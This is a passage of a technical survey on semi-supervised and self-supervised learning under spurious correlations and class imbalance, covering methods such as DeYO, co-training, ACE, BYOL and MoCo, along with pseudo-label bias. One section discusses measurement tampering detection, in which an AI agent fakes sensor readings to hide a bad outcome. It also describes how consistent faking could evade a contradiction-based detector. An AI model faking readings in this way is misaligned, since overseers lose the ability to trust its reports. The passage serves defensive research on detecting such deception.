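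The paper's method, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), tries to filter out such examples. It cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the bird's shape but keeps most of the colours and textures. It then measures how much the probability of the pseudo-label falls. If the probability of "waterbird" drops from 0.97 to 0.60, the prediction depended on shape, and DeYO trains on the image. If it drops only to 0.95, the prediction probably came from the background, and DeYO leaves the image out. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 9 points over the unadapted model, but it relies on knowing in advance that shape is the reliable feature.

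The amount of unlabelled data may also matter. Chen and colleagues had tens of thousands of target images in each experiment. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits with very few unlabelled target examples, and some existing methods did worse than training on the source labels alone. The paper attributes the weakness of pseudo-labelling methods to spurious correlations that produce wrong labels, which then spread during training.

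Even without an obvious spurious feature, low entropy doesn't guarantee a good classifier. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on blurred photographs, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was nearly the same across runs, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so entropy would not have helped in choosing among them.

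Shamsi and colleagues respond by adapting several copies of the model at once and averaging their predictions. With three copies, each trained with a different optimisation algorithm, average accuracy on the blurred photographs rose from 38.4% to 55.9%. Adding a penalty that pushed the copies towards different solutions raised it to 56.9%.

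## When every labelled example fits both the true and the spurious feature

If every labelled woman is blonde and no labelled man is, a network that has learned only hair colour fits the labels as well as one that has learned only faces. Hair colour alone fitted every label in Chen and colleagues' CelebA experiment too, but their network had learned enough about faces for self-training to help. Another network might have learned only hair colour.

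A spurious correlation is complete when the spurious feature predicts the label without exception in the source data but not in the target data. The task is then underspecified, because several classifiers fit the labelled data equally well. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that held-out source data can't distinguish these classifiers either, because they give the same answers there. In their example, the labelled data has cows on grass and camels on sand, and the label of a single cow in the desert would show whether the label depends on the animal or the background. Whichever feature a network learns, its pseudo-labels for the unlabelled data can depend on that feature too.

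### A shape network and a texture network

In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) trained two networks that could not easily use the same features. One received only the edges in each photograph, extracted with the Canny algorithm, so it had to rely on shape and could not detect hair colour. The other, a BagNet, received the whole photograph but processed it in small patches, so it relied on texture and colour.

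The two networks were then trained on each other's predictions by co-training, which Blum and Mitchell had used on web pages. Each network first trained on the labelled photographs and predicted a label for every unlabelled one. For each class, the networks took turns adding the photograph they were most confident about to a shared pool. The pool held 5% of the unlabelled data in the first round, 10% in the second and all of it after 20 rounds. In each round, both networks continued training on the labelled photographs and the pool. If both were confident about a photograph but disagreed, it could enter the pool twice, with different labels. At the end, a standard network was trained from scratch on the labelled photographs and the final pool.

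For the CelebA test, Jain and colleagues labelled 500 blond women and 500 men who were not blond. The unlabelled data had 1,000 photographs for each combination of gender and hair colour. A classifier that used only hair colour would be 50.2% accurate on the test set.

| Network | Labels only | Self-training | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canny (shape) | 80.90% | 85.73% | 89.64% |
| BagNet (texture) | 69.35% | 64.89% | 91.44% |
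| Standard | 67.07% | 71.57% | 91.99% (trained on the final pool) |

Self-training made the BagNet worse, even though half of the unlabelled photographs did not fit the correlation. Jain and colleagues explain that the BagNet labelled many of these photographs by hair colour, and that training on the wrong labels suppressed its other features. In co-training, the Canny network labelled these photographs more accurately.

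The Canny network improved too, so the BagNet must have learned something useful besides hair colour. Two networks can correct each other if they make mistakes on different photographs. On STL-10, with no added spurious feature, Jain and colleagues measured the correlation between the sets of test images that two networks classified correctly. It was 0.52 for two Canny networks with different random starts, but only 0.21 for a Canny network and a BagNet.

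Having two networks is not enough by itself. On CIFAR-10 with 100 labels per class, co-training two standard networks gave about 65% accuracy for each, barely more than self-training one of them (64%). Co-training a BagNet with a network trained on a softer kind of edge image gave 74% and 72%. Combining the networks only after training did not work on CelebA, where an ensemble of the self-trained Canny network and BagNet was 84.1% accurate, less than the Canny network alone.

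Most of the gain on CelebA came from non-blond women. Standard networks trained on the pseudo-labels classified 35% of these women correctly when the labels came from the self-trained BagNet, 77% when they came from the self-trained Canny network, and 87% after co-training. For blond men, co-training did about as well as the Canny network alone (79% against 78%), though the test set has only 180 blond men.

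The method assumes that at least one network can't easily use the spurious feature. Edge images meet this assumption when the spurious feature is a colour, because they contain no colour. If the spurious feature were a hat, its outline would remain visible in the edge image, and the Canny network might learn the hat instead of the face.

### Training classifiers to disagree

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) use a method called ACE to train two classifiers, usually two output layers (heads) on one shared network. Both must fit the labelled data but disagree on some of the unlabelled data. Ideally, one learns faces and the other learns hair colour. The method doesn't require anyone to guess what kind of feature is misleading.

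Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the probabilities of "woman" that the two heads give an unlabelled photograph $x$. The program scores how likely it is that the first head answers "woman" and the second "man", and the reverse:

$$s_{10}(x) = p_1(x)\,(1-p_2(x)), \qquad s_{01}(x) = (1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x).$$

It takes the $k$ photographs with the highest $s_{10}$ as the set $T_{10}$ and the $k$ with the highest $s_{01}$ as $T_{01}$. The loss on the unlabelled data is

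$$L_T = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{10}} \log s_{10}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{01}} \log s_{01}(x).$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy of both heads on the labelled photographs together with a weighted version of this loss. This is a form of self-training in which the pseudo-label is a pair of opposite answers.

Suppose the heads give a photograph of a brown-haired woman probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives it an $s_{10}$ of 0.36. A photograph of a blond woman that both heads give 0.95 scores only 0.05, so the program is much more likely to select the first. Training then pushes the first photograph's probabilities towards 1 and 0, which makes the first head rely more on the face and the second more on hair. This amplifies small differences between the heads and leaves alone the photographs on which both features agree.

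$k$ comes from an assumed minimum for the mix rate, the share of unlabelled examples on which the two features disagree. With a minimum of 0.1 and batches of 64 photographs, $k$ is 3. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of classifiers can reach zero loss only if each kind of disagreement is at least as common as assumed. If one kind is rarer, the program has to select photographs on which the features agree, and the loss penalises the correct pair for agreeing.

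Two earlier methods make stricter assumptions. DivDis, from Lee and colleagues, trains the heads to be statistically independent, which suits a mix rate of 0.5 when the classes are balanced. D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), rewards disagreement on every unlabelled example, which suits a mix rate of 1.

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six tasks with complete correlations, at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. The tasks included versions of Waterbirds and CelebA without exceptions in the labelled data, and a language task in which negation words predicted the label. They measured how accurately the heads recovered both features. ACE with an assumed minimum mix rate of 0.1 did best at 0.1, while ACE with a minimum of 0.5 did best from 0.5 upwards but poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as expected from their assumptions.

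They also tested the original Waterbirds, which has some exceptions among the labelled photographs and a mix rate of 0.5 in the target data:

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, minimum 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

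The difference in worst-group accuracy between DivDis and the better version of ACE is within the variation between runs. ACE's clearer advantage is that its other head learned the background. The large difference between the two versions of ACE shows how much its results depend on the assumed minimum. Daniels and colleagues propose raising this minimum until the loss on held-out data increases sharply, but they used test results to decide what counts as a sharp increase.

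### Do the classifiers include the right one?

Disagreement doesn't guarantee that either classifier is right. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove that for 1,000 unlabelled examples of a two-class task, there can be 1,999 classifiers that all fit the labelled data, agree with one another on at most half of the unlabelled examples, and are no better than chance. The methods work in practice because networks favour some features over others, so the result depends on the network. In one experiment, they built two sets of unlabelled images to go with the same labelled images and ran D-BAT with each set. A simple fully connected network reached 89.2% with the first set and 55.4% with the second, while a convolutional network reached 56.7% and 77.0%. Training up to five classifiers instead of two brought no meaningful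 improvement.

Someone must then choose between the heads. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few target examples on which the heads disagree most. If one head is always right on such examples, one label is enough to identify it. If it is right on 80% of them, the chance of choosing it is 80% with one label and 90% with a majority vote of three. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels. On Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis then had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Applying the same selection step to two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background.

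A person can also choose between heads without target labels. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle. Grad-CAM showed that one head used the digit and the other the vehicle, so a person who knew the task could choose the right head using a single labelled image.

In Daniels and colleagues' language-model application, the structure of the problem determines which head to keep. In measurement tampering detection, a model learns from sensor readings whether an outcome is good, for instance whether a diamond is still in its vault. The readings in the trusted data are always accurate, so "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report that it is there" have the same labels. In the untrusted data, an AI agent may have faked the readings, but it does so only when the outcome is bad. The two concepts can therefore disagree only when the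 sensors report that the diamond is there and it is not, so the correct head is the one that predicts "no" when the heads disagree.

Daniels and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, each on one such dataset. ACE separated real from faked good outcomes better than DivDis and the simpler baselines did. The best method was a classifier trained to recognise contradictions between the sensors. ACE came within a point of it on the diamond data but was further behind on a set of generated stories. Since ACE doesn't use these contradictions, it might still work against an agent that fakes all the readings consistently.

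Choosing a feature is harder when there are no labels at all. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for getting true answers from a language model without task labels. One of them, CCS, trains a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to give confident and opposite scores to "yes" and "no" answers to the same question. Many features other than truth meet this requirement. On political statements, most methods found the statement's political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct. Combining several predictors, in the hope that one had found the truth, helped only partly.

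### If the unlabelled data contain no counterexamples

Jain and colleagues repeated their test with unlabelled photographs of 2,000 blond women and 2,000 men who were not blond, so pseudo-labels based on hair colour were always right. Self-training left the BagNet almost unchanged, at 69.2%, but co-training still raised it from 69.4% to 76.5%. They attribute this to the Canny network's mistakes. When it labels a blond woman "man", the pseudo-label is wrong but contradicts the hair-colour rule, so the BagNet is discouraged from relying on it. However, the standard network trained on the final pool reached only 78.5%, below the 80.9% that the Canny network reached with the labels alone. Without counterexamples, most of the benefit came from choosing a network that can't detect hair colour, and the unlabelled data added little.

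Disagreement methods cannot separate the two features when the unlabelled data contain no counterexamples. Benoit and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples for DivDis and D-BAT on images that paired digits with vehicles, and both methods fell to chance as the share approached zero. They did not test ACE, but its loss implies a similar failure. If the assumed minimum share of counterexamples is zero, ACE selects no photographs and reduces to ordinary training. If the minimum is higher, the heads must agree on labelled blond women but disagree on some unlabelled ones, which they can do only by memorising photographs or using an unrelated feature, such as glasses. Labelling more target photographs would not help to choose between hair colour and face either, because each label would fit both.

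Information about which feature is the true one must then come from outside the labelled examples, such as from the class names. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) uses these names to find spurious features without counterexamples. Its method, BEE, relies on a pre-trained model such as CLIP, which represents images and words in the same space. BEE sets the initial weights of a linear classifier to the representations of the class names, then trains the classifier on the labelled images. It uses a language model and a dictionary to remove concepts related to the classes themselves, then lists the remaining concepts that most closely match the trained weights.

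BEE identified "firemen" as a spurious feature of the "fire truck" class in an ImageNet classifier. Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 images of a peafowl, and the classifier recognised the bird in all of them. When they added firemen to the prompt, it recognised the peafowl in 5.3% of the images and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". BEE can guide people in choosing which counterexamples to collect or generate, but it doesn't correct the classifier.

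## Pre-training without labels on imbalanced data

The methods described so far start from labelled examples, so a network can learn early on to ignore any feature that the labels don't require. Self-supervised pre-training introduces labels only after a network has learned general features from unlabelled images, often through a consistency objective. This stage uses no pseudo-labels, so it avoids any bias a pseudo-labeller might have towards the common classes. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, found that class imbalance harms self-supervised features less than features learned from labels, though later work has found conditions under which it harms self-supervised features a great deal.

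### Making two views agree

BYOL, SimSiam and MoCo v2 each train a network to represent two randomly augmented copies of an image, called views, by similar vectors. A network can make all views agree perfectly by outputting the same vector for every image, but it then learns nothing. This failure is called collapse. Labelled examples prevent it in FixMatch, but these methods pre-train without labels.

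Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced BYOL, which uses two copies of the network. The online network processes one view, and a small additional network, the predictor, uses the result to predict what the target network outputs for the other view. If $p$ is the prediction and $z'$ the target's output, both scaled to length 1, the loss is

$$\lVert p - z' \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,p\cdot z'.$$

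Gradient descent changes only the online network and its predictor. The target's parameters $\xi$ slowly follow the online parameters $\theta$:

$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta.$$

With $m = 0.99$, the target moves 1% of the way towards the online network at each step.

Collapse would still give the lowest possible loss, but BYOL never adjusts the target to reduce the loss. Grill and colleagues suggest that this makes collapse unstable. If the predictor is nearly optimal, its remaining error is the part of the target's output that can't be predicted from the online output, and throwing away information can't make that part smaller. Their experiments fit this account. A linear classifier on BYOL's features was 72.5% accurate on ImageNet. Accuracy was 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% when the target copied the online network immediately. Training with a target that had fixed random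 parameters gave 18.8%, although the random network's own features gave 1.4%.

SimSiam (Chen and He, 2020, *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*) does not use the slow copy. One network processes both views, with a predictor on one side, and the other side's output is treated as a constant when computing the gradient, much as pseudo-labels are in FixMatch. This gave 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet. When the gradient also flowed through the other side, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing. The predictor has to be on the side that receives the gradient. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports that moving it to the constant side reduced accuracy from 66.62% to 1%.

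MoCo v2, from Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, is a contrastive method, which means that it also pushes different images apart. Let $q$ and $k^+$ represent the two views of one image and $k_1,\dots,k_K$ represent other images. The loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(q\cdot k^+/t)}{\exp(q\cdot k^+/t) + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(q\cdot k_j/t)},$$

where $t$ is a constant, 0.2 in the best setting. Suppose there are 1,000 other images. A collapsed network can't tell the matching view from the rest, so its loss is $\log 1001 = 6.9$. If the matching view has a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0, the loss is 2.5. MoCo v2 keeps the other images in a queue filled from earlier batches, whereas SimCLR, a similar method, takes them from the current batch and therefore needs large batches.

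### ImageNet with a long tail

Liu and colleagues started from ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed subset of ImageNet with 115,846 photographs in 1,000 classes. It has a few common classes and many rare ones, ranging from 1,280 photographs down to 5. They made a more imbalanced subset of 80,218 photographs, in which the rarest class has 3, and also reduced both subsets to as little as an eighth of their size. For CIFAR-10, they cut the rarest class from 5,000 images to 500 or 50. They paired every imbalanced dataset with a balanced one of the same size, so that a difference in accuracy would reflect the imbalance and not the amount of data.

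They pre-trained networks with and without labels and tested the features in two ways. A linear probe freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on top, here with the full, balanced ImageNet training set. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, here on four other datasets (birds, cars, pets and aircraft), and they averaged the four accuracies. The classifier always learned from balanced or separate data, so the imbalance could do harm only through the features. Their measure is the relative gap,

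$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{imbalanced}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy after pre-training on each dataset. The table gives both accuracies for ImageNet-LT and its reduced versions, with the relative gap in brackets.

| Images | Labels, ImageNet | MoCo v2, ImageNet | Labels, other datasets | MoCo v2, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 54.3 → 52.9 (2.6%) | 50.4 → 49.5 (1.8%) | 76.6 → 75.5 (1.4%) | 80.3 → 80.2 (0.1%) |
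| 58,000 | 46.1 → 44.0 (4.6%) | 40.9 → 39.5 (3.4%) | 71.9 → 70.4 (2.1%) | 79.7 → 79.5 (0.3%) |
| 29,000 | 40.5 → 37.3 (7.9%) | 37.0 → 36.6 (1.1%) | 67.4 → 65.8 (2.4%) | 77.4 → 77.8 (−0.5%) |
| 14,000 | 26.3 → 24.9 (5.3%) | 30.8 → 30.5 (1.0%) | 59.1 → 57.8 (2.2%) | 77.0 → 77.3 (−0.4%) |

The gap was smaller without labels in every configuration, including those with SimSiam and CIFAR-10. On the other datasets it was practically zero. With 116,000 images and the ImageNet test, though, the gap was only half a percentage point smaller without labels (0.9 points, against 1.4 with them), and the reported variation doesn't cover repeated pre-training. The consistency across dataset sizes is therefore better evidence than any single row.

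A smaller gap doesn't mean better features. On ImageNet, supervised training on 116,000 imbalanced images (52.9%) beat MoCo v2 on balanced ones (50.4%), and MoCo v2 did better only with 14,000 images. On the other datasets, MoCo v2 did better at every size. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing the methods on datasets of equal size favours supervised training, because unlabelled images are easier to collect.

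*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) reports a separate test on ImageNet-LT with a similar outcome. Supervised features lost 3.17% of their accuracy under imbalance, and MoCo v2 features lost 0.71%. On classes with fewer than 20 images, supervised accuracy fell from 44.9% to 41.0%, while MoCo v2 rose slightly from 30.6% to 31.0%, so the supervised features were still ten points better on these classes. In the same experiments, supervised training was more robust than MoCo v2 to corrupted images. When every pre-training image had its patches or pixels shuffled, or its brightness distorted, MoCo v2 lost 28.0% of its accuracy on average and supervised training lost 6.65%, probably because random crops of a shuffled image no longer show the same arrangement.

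### Three classes and two directions

Liu and colleagues think self-supervised features hold up because they include properties of the common classes that the labels don't require but the rare classes need. They proved this for a small artificial problem. An input is a list of $d$ numbers, of which two directions, $e_1$ and $e_2$, carry information:

| Class | Value along $e_1$ | Value along $e_2$ |
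|---|---|---|
| 1 (common) | 1 | 0 or $-d^{1/5}$, at random |
| 2 (common) | −1 | 0 or $-d^{1/5}$, at random |
| 3 (rare) | 0 | 1 |

Every direction also has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $d^{-1/5}$, and the rare class has at most $d^{1/5}$ examples. With $d = 100{,}000$, the large value along $e_2$ is $-10$, the noise is 0.1 and there are at most 10 rare examples. Telling class 1 from class 2 requires only $e_1$, while recognising class 3 requires $e_2$.

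The supervised model is a two-layer linear network with the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin. It could use $e_2$ to identify the rare class, but memorising the noise in the ten examples takes smaller weights. Each example's noise is small in any single direction, but its total length is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 32$, and the noise in different examples points in nearly perpendicular directions. A weight vector of length 0.1 along the noise of the ten examples therefore raises all their scores by about 1, whereas the same increase through $e_2$ takes a weight of length 1. As a result, the trained model relies on the noise, which doesn't help it classify new examples of the rare class.

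The self-supervised model is a matrix $W$ that makes two randomly perturbed copies of an input agree. Its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(W(x+\xi))\cdot(W(x+\xi'))\bigr] + \tfrac12 \lVert W^\top W\rVert_F^2 .$$

The perturbations $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are independent, so they cancel out on average, and the loss is smallest when the features lie along the directions in which the inputs themselves have the largest average square. For the common classes, this average is 50 along $e_2$, 1 along $e_1$ and 0.01 in a direction of pure noise. The model therefore learns $e_2$ from classes 1 and 2, although $e_2$ doesn't help to distinguish them. In the theorem, supervised features give $e_2$ a squared weight at most of order $d^{-1/10}$, while self-supervised features recover $e_2$ up to an error of order $d^{-1/5}$.

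The result depends on $e_2$ varying strongly within the common classes. If only the ten rare examples varied along it, they would contribute almost nothing to the average. The argument also does not depend on $e_2$ being informative, so the model would learn a strongly varying background just as readily.

Liu and colleagues tested the explanation on images made from halves of CIFAR-10 pictures. Five common classes had 5,000 images each, with a left half that matched the label and a right half from a random picture. Five rare classes had 10 images each, with a blank left half and a right half that matched the label. After pre-training, they trained a linear classifier on 25,000 labelled images of the rare classes. It was 70.1% accurate with SimCLR features and 44.3% with supervised ones. Supervised pre-training on the 50 rare images alone gave 36.5%, about the same as a random network. Grad-CAM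 showed that the supervised network mostly used the left half of an image, while the SimCLR network used both halves.

The design makes this an easy test for SimCLR. The random right halves came from all ten classes, so about 12,500 of them would have shown objects from the rare classes. The test confirms that SimCLR learns features unrelated to the labels, but the common classes in a real dataset rarely contain so many of the features needed to recognise the rare ones.

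### A regulariser for rare examples

Some overfitting remained. In one version of CIFAR-10, with five common and five rare classes, SimSiam's loss was higher on new images than on training images by 0.035 for the common classes and 0.081 for the rare ones. Liu and colleagues reduced the overfitting with a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM finds the small change to the parameters that would increase the loss most, then updates the network to lower the loss at that changed point. This favours solutions where small parameter changes have little effect on the loss, which tend to work better on new data.

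The variant, rwSAM, gives rare examples more influence over which change to guard against. Without labels, it has to guess which examples are rare, so it counts how many others have similar features:

$$w_i = \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\bigl(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\bigr)\Bigr)^{-\alpha}.$$

$K$ is a Gaussian function that is large when the features $f(x_i)$ and $f(x_j)$ are close. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used for ImageNet, an example in a region a hundred times sparser gets ten times the weight.

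On the same version of CIFAR-10, rwSAM raised SimSiam's accuracy from 84.3% to 85.6%, compared with 85.8% after balanced pre-training, and the loss difference for the rare classes fell to 0.066. For MoCo v2 pre-trained on ImageNet-LT, rwSAM raised average accuracy on the four other datasets from 80.3% to 81.4%. Ordinary SAM achieved 80.9%, so about half of that gain did not come from reweighting by rarity. These comparisons also favour the imbalanced networks, because the balanced ones were trained without SAM.

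### Batches with few classes

Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that many self-supervised methods are poorly suited to imbalanced data. To prevent collapse, these methods spread the representations out, and this creates a preference for features that divide a batch into groups of equal size. The preference is explicit in a method called MSN, which assigns each view probabilities $p_n$ over a set of clusters and minimises

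$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n^+, p_n) - \lambda H(\bar p).$$

The first term makes the two views of an image agree. The second rewards high entropy in the average assignment $\bar p$, which is greatest when all clusters are equally common. Suppose there are two clusters and a batch is 90% landbirds and 10% waterbirds. Clustering by species gives an entropy of 0.33, while clustering by brightness gives 0.69 if half the photographs are dark, so the loss favours brightness over species.

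Assran and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by changing only how images were grouped into batches. Normal batches contained 960 classes, while few-class batches contained 8 for SimCLR and 2 for MSN and VICReg (a method that spreads representations by making their components uncorrelated). Each image was equally likely to appear during training under either grouping. Few-class batches reduced ImageNet accuracy by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for both MSN and VICReg. Accuracy changed by only 0.1 points for MAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, and 0.8 for data2vec. Neither of these two methods compares images within a batch.

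This doesn't contradict the results on ImageNet-LT. A batch with two classes is far more lopsided than a random batch from a long-tailed dataset with a thousand classes. SimSiam has no term that spreads representations out, and MoCo v2's queue, which mixes images from many batches, may protect it. But the experiment shows that robustness to imbalance depends on the method and isn't a general property of self-supervised learning. Assran and colleagues also changed MSN to encourage clusters of very unequal sizes, which improved its features when they pre-trained it on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally long-tailed collection of species photographs.

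### Features that are themselves rare

In the theorem with three classes, the rare class needs a feature that is common elsewhere. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the feature itself is rare. In its simplified transformer, a neuron learns a feature with a strength proportional to the feature's frequency relative to the most common one, so a feature that is a tenth as common ends up about a tenth as strong. Imbalance also leaves fewer neurons that respond to only one feature, so the network has to be larger to represent all the features.

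They recommend pruning, which earlier researchers had tried without a theory. At each step, the program temporarily switches off the neurons with the smallest weights, computes the loss, and then updates the whole network. Rare features have small weights, so pruning removes them. This raises the loss on images containing those features, which gives these images more influence over the update.

| Dataset | Largest class / smallest | Accuracy | With pruning | Gap, common − rare | With pruning |
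|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.93% | 91.52% | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.24% | 81.31% | 5.69 | 5.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.12% | 54.93% | 7.11 | 4.38 |
| ImageNet | 256 | 63.21% | 65.12% | 8.47 | 7.21 |

The gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common fifth of the classes and the rarest fifth. The fall from 90.93% to 74.24% on CIFAR-10 looks far worse than anything in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but it is probably partly due to a smaller dataset, since researchers usually create imbalance by removing images. Pruning raised accuracy by 7 points on the most imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and barely changed the gap, so in that case it improved the features in general, not just those of the rare classes.

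Other researchers change the data instead. *Divide and Contrast* (2021) clusters a large uncurated collection by its features and trains a separate network on each cluster, so that each network has to distinguish similar images. *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025) starts from the premise that self-supervised models need balanced and diverse data to compete with supervised ones. It describes hierarchical k-means, which clusters the data repeatedly and samples evenly from the clusters. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) explains that this gives rare concepts a larger share of the training set without labels, and that researchers have also used the method on microscope slides. Hierarchical k-means can only balance groups that the existing features separate, so it won't help with a rare class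 if the network that produced those features confuses it with a common one.

### Spurious features without labels

Pre-training without labels can still teach a model to rely on irrelevant features, even though a feature is spurious only in relation to a label. Two views of one image often share an irrelevant feature, and the model can easily lower its loss by matching the views on that feature. For example, two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, while other photographs have different ones. When Grill and colleagues removed every augmentation except cropping, SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.9% to 40.3%. BYOL, which doesn't have to tell images apart, fell from 72.5% to 59.4%. Researchers solve this by randomly distorting the colours, but to do so they have to know that colour is the problem.

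Backgrounds are harder to remove. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated how often the usual augmentations make one group of images look like another, by training a classifier to distinguish the two groups and measuring its errors on augmented images. Across four datasets, augmentation was more likely to make images look alike if they shared a spurious attribute but differed in class than if they shared a class but differed in the attribute. In Waterbirds, for example, a crop can hide the kind of bird more easily than the forest behind it. They represent this as a graph, similar to one from HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in which the link between two images is stronger the more likely augmentation is to produce both from the same photograph. Different kinds of bird on the same background then have stronger links than birds of one kind on different backgrounds,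 which encourages the network to group images by background.

Hamidieh and colleagues prove for a simplified case that a linear classifier trained on features learned without labels can rely on a spurious attribute even if all groups are the same size during pre-training. In their experiments with SimSiam, balancing the groups did not reliably help. Their method, LateTVG, prunes the later layers of the network to create altered views of the features. It improved worst-group accuracy on four datasets without using group labels.

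Balancing can still help if the problem is too few counterexamples. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a type of noise or distortion to each CIFAR-10 image. The type matched the class for 95% of the images and was random for the rest. SimCLR, which uses no labels, made the two views of an image agree sooner for images that followed the correlation than for those that broke it. Networks trained with labels also learn the images that follow the correlation sooner.

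Their method, LA-SSL, uses this delay to find the counterexamples. It records the average similarity $s_i$ between the two views of each image over past epochs and samples the image with a probability proportional to

$$h(s_i) = \max\bigl(0,\; s^* - \gamma(s_i - s^*)\bigr),$$

where $s^*$ is a low percentile of all the similarities. With made-up values of $s^* = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 2$, an image with a similarity of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, one at 0.7 gets 0.4, and one at 0.9 drops out until its similarity falls. LA-SSL improved the accuracy of linear classifiers on this dataset, on hair colour in CelebA (where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond) and on chest X-rays in which younger patients more often have no findings. An image can also be slow to learn because it is blurred or unusual, and LA-SSL has no means of telling such images from useful counterexamples.

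Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, change the views themselves. They locate the bird in each Waterbirds photograph, use an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around it, and treat two versions with different backgrounds as the matching pair in a contrastive loss, so the model has to match them by the bird. After fine-tuning with the worst-group loss, accuracy on the worst group was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% for the same generated photographs without the contrastive stage and 91.6% for the worst-group loss on the original photographs alone. The 0.9-point gain over this last, older method is within the variation between runs. The procedure also needs class names to locate the birds and group labels for fine-tuning, so it loses the main advantage of pre-training without labels.

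## Pseudo-labels on imbalanced data: how the bias grows and how it is corrected

Pre-training without labels only postpones the problem of rare classes, because a classifier still has to be trained on the features. When that classifier labels more images for its own training, the pseudo-labels are often more imbalanced than the images' true classes.

### From 9:1 to 19:1

Suppose that 1,000 unlabelled photographs show 900 members of a common class A and 100 of a rare class B. A classifier trained on similarly imbalanced labels recognises 99% of A and 40% of B:

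| True class | Pseudo-label A | Pseudo-label B |
|---|---|---|
| A (900) | 891 | 9 |
| B (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 951 | 49 |

The ratio of A to B is 9:1 in the photographs and about 19:1 in the pseudo-labels. Recall, the share of a class that the classifier finds, is 40% for B. Precision, the share of its answers for a class that are right, is still 82% for B (40 of 49). But there are too few B labels, and 60 photographs of B go into the next round labelled A.

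A new model would stay at 19:1 if it fitted every pseudo-label exactly, but in practice models don't, and the label they give an ambiguous photograph depends heavily on how common each class was in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B are the ratio of the class frequencies multiplied by how much more typical the photograph is of A than of B. With frequencies of 9:1, a photograph is labelled B only if it is at least nine times as typical of B as of A. With 19:1, it has to be at least 19 times as typical, so some photographs of B that were previously labelled correctly are now labelled A.

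The effect of further rounds can be estimated roughly by assuming that the evidence for each class follows a bell curve of the same width, and that each new model changes only by adopting the class frequencies of the latest pseudo-labels. Under these assumptions, the recall of B falls from 40% to 35% and then 31% in the next two rounds. It levels off at about 24%, when the pseudo-labels have a class ratio of about 36:1.

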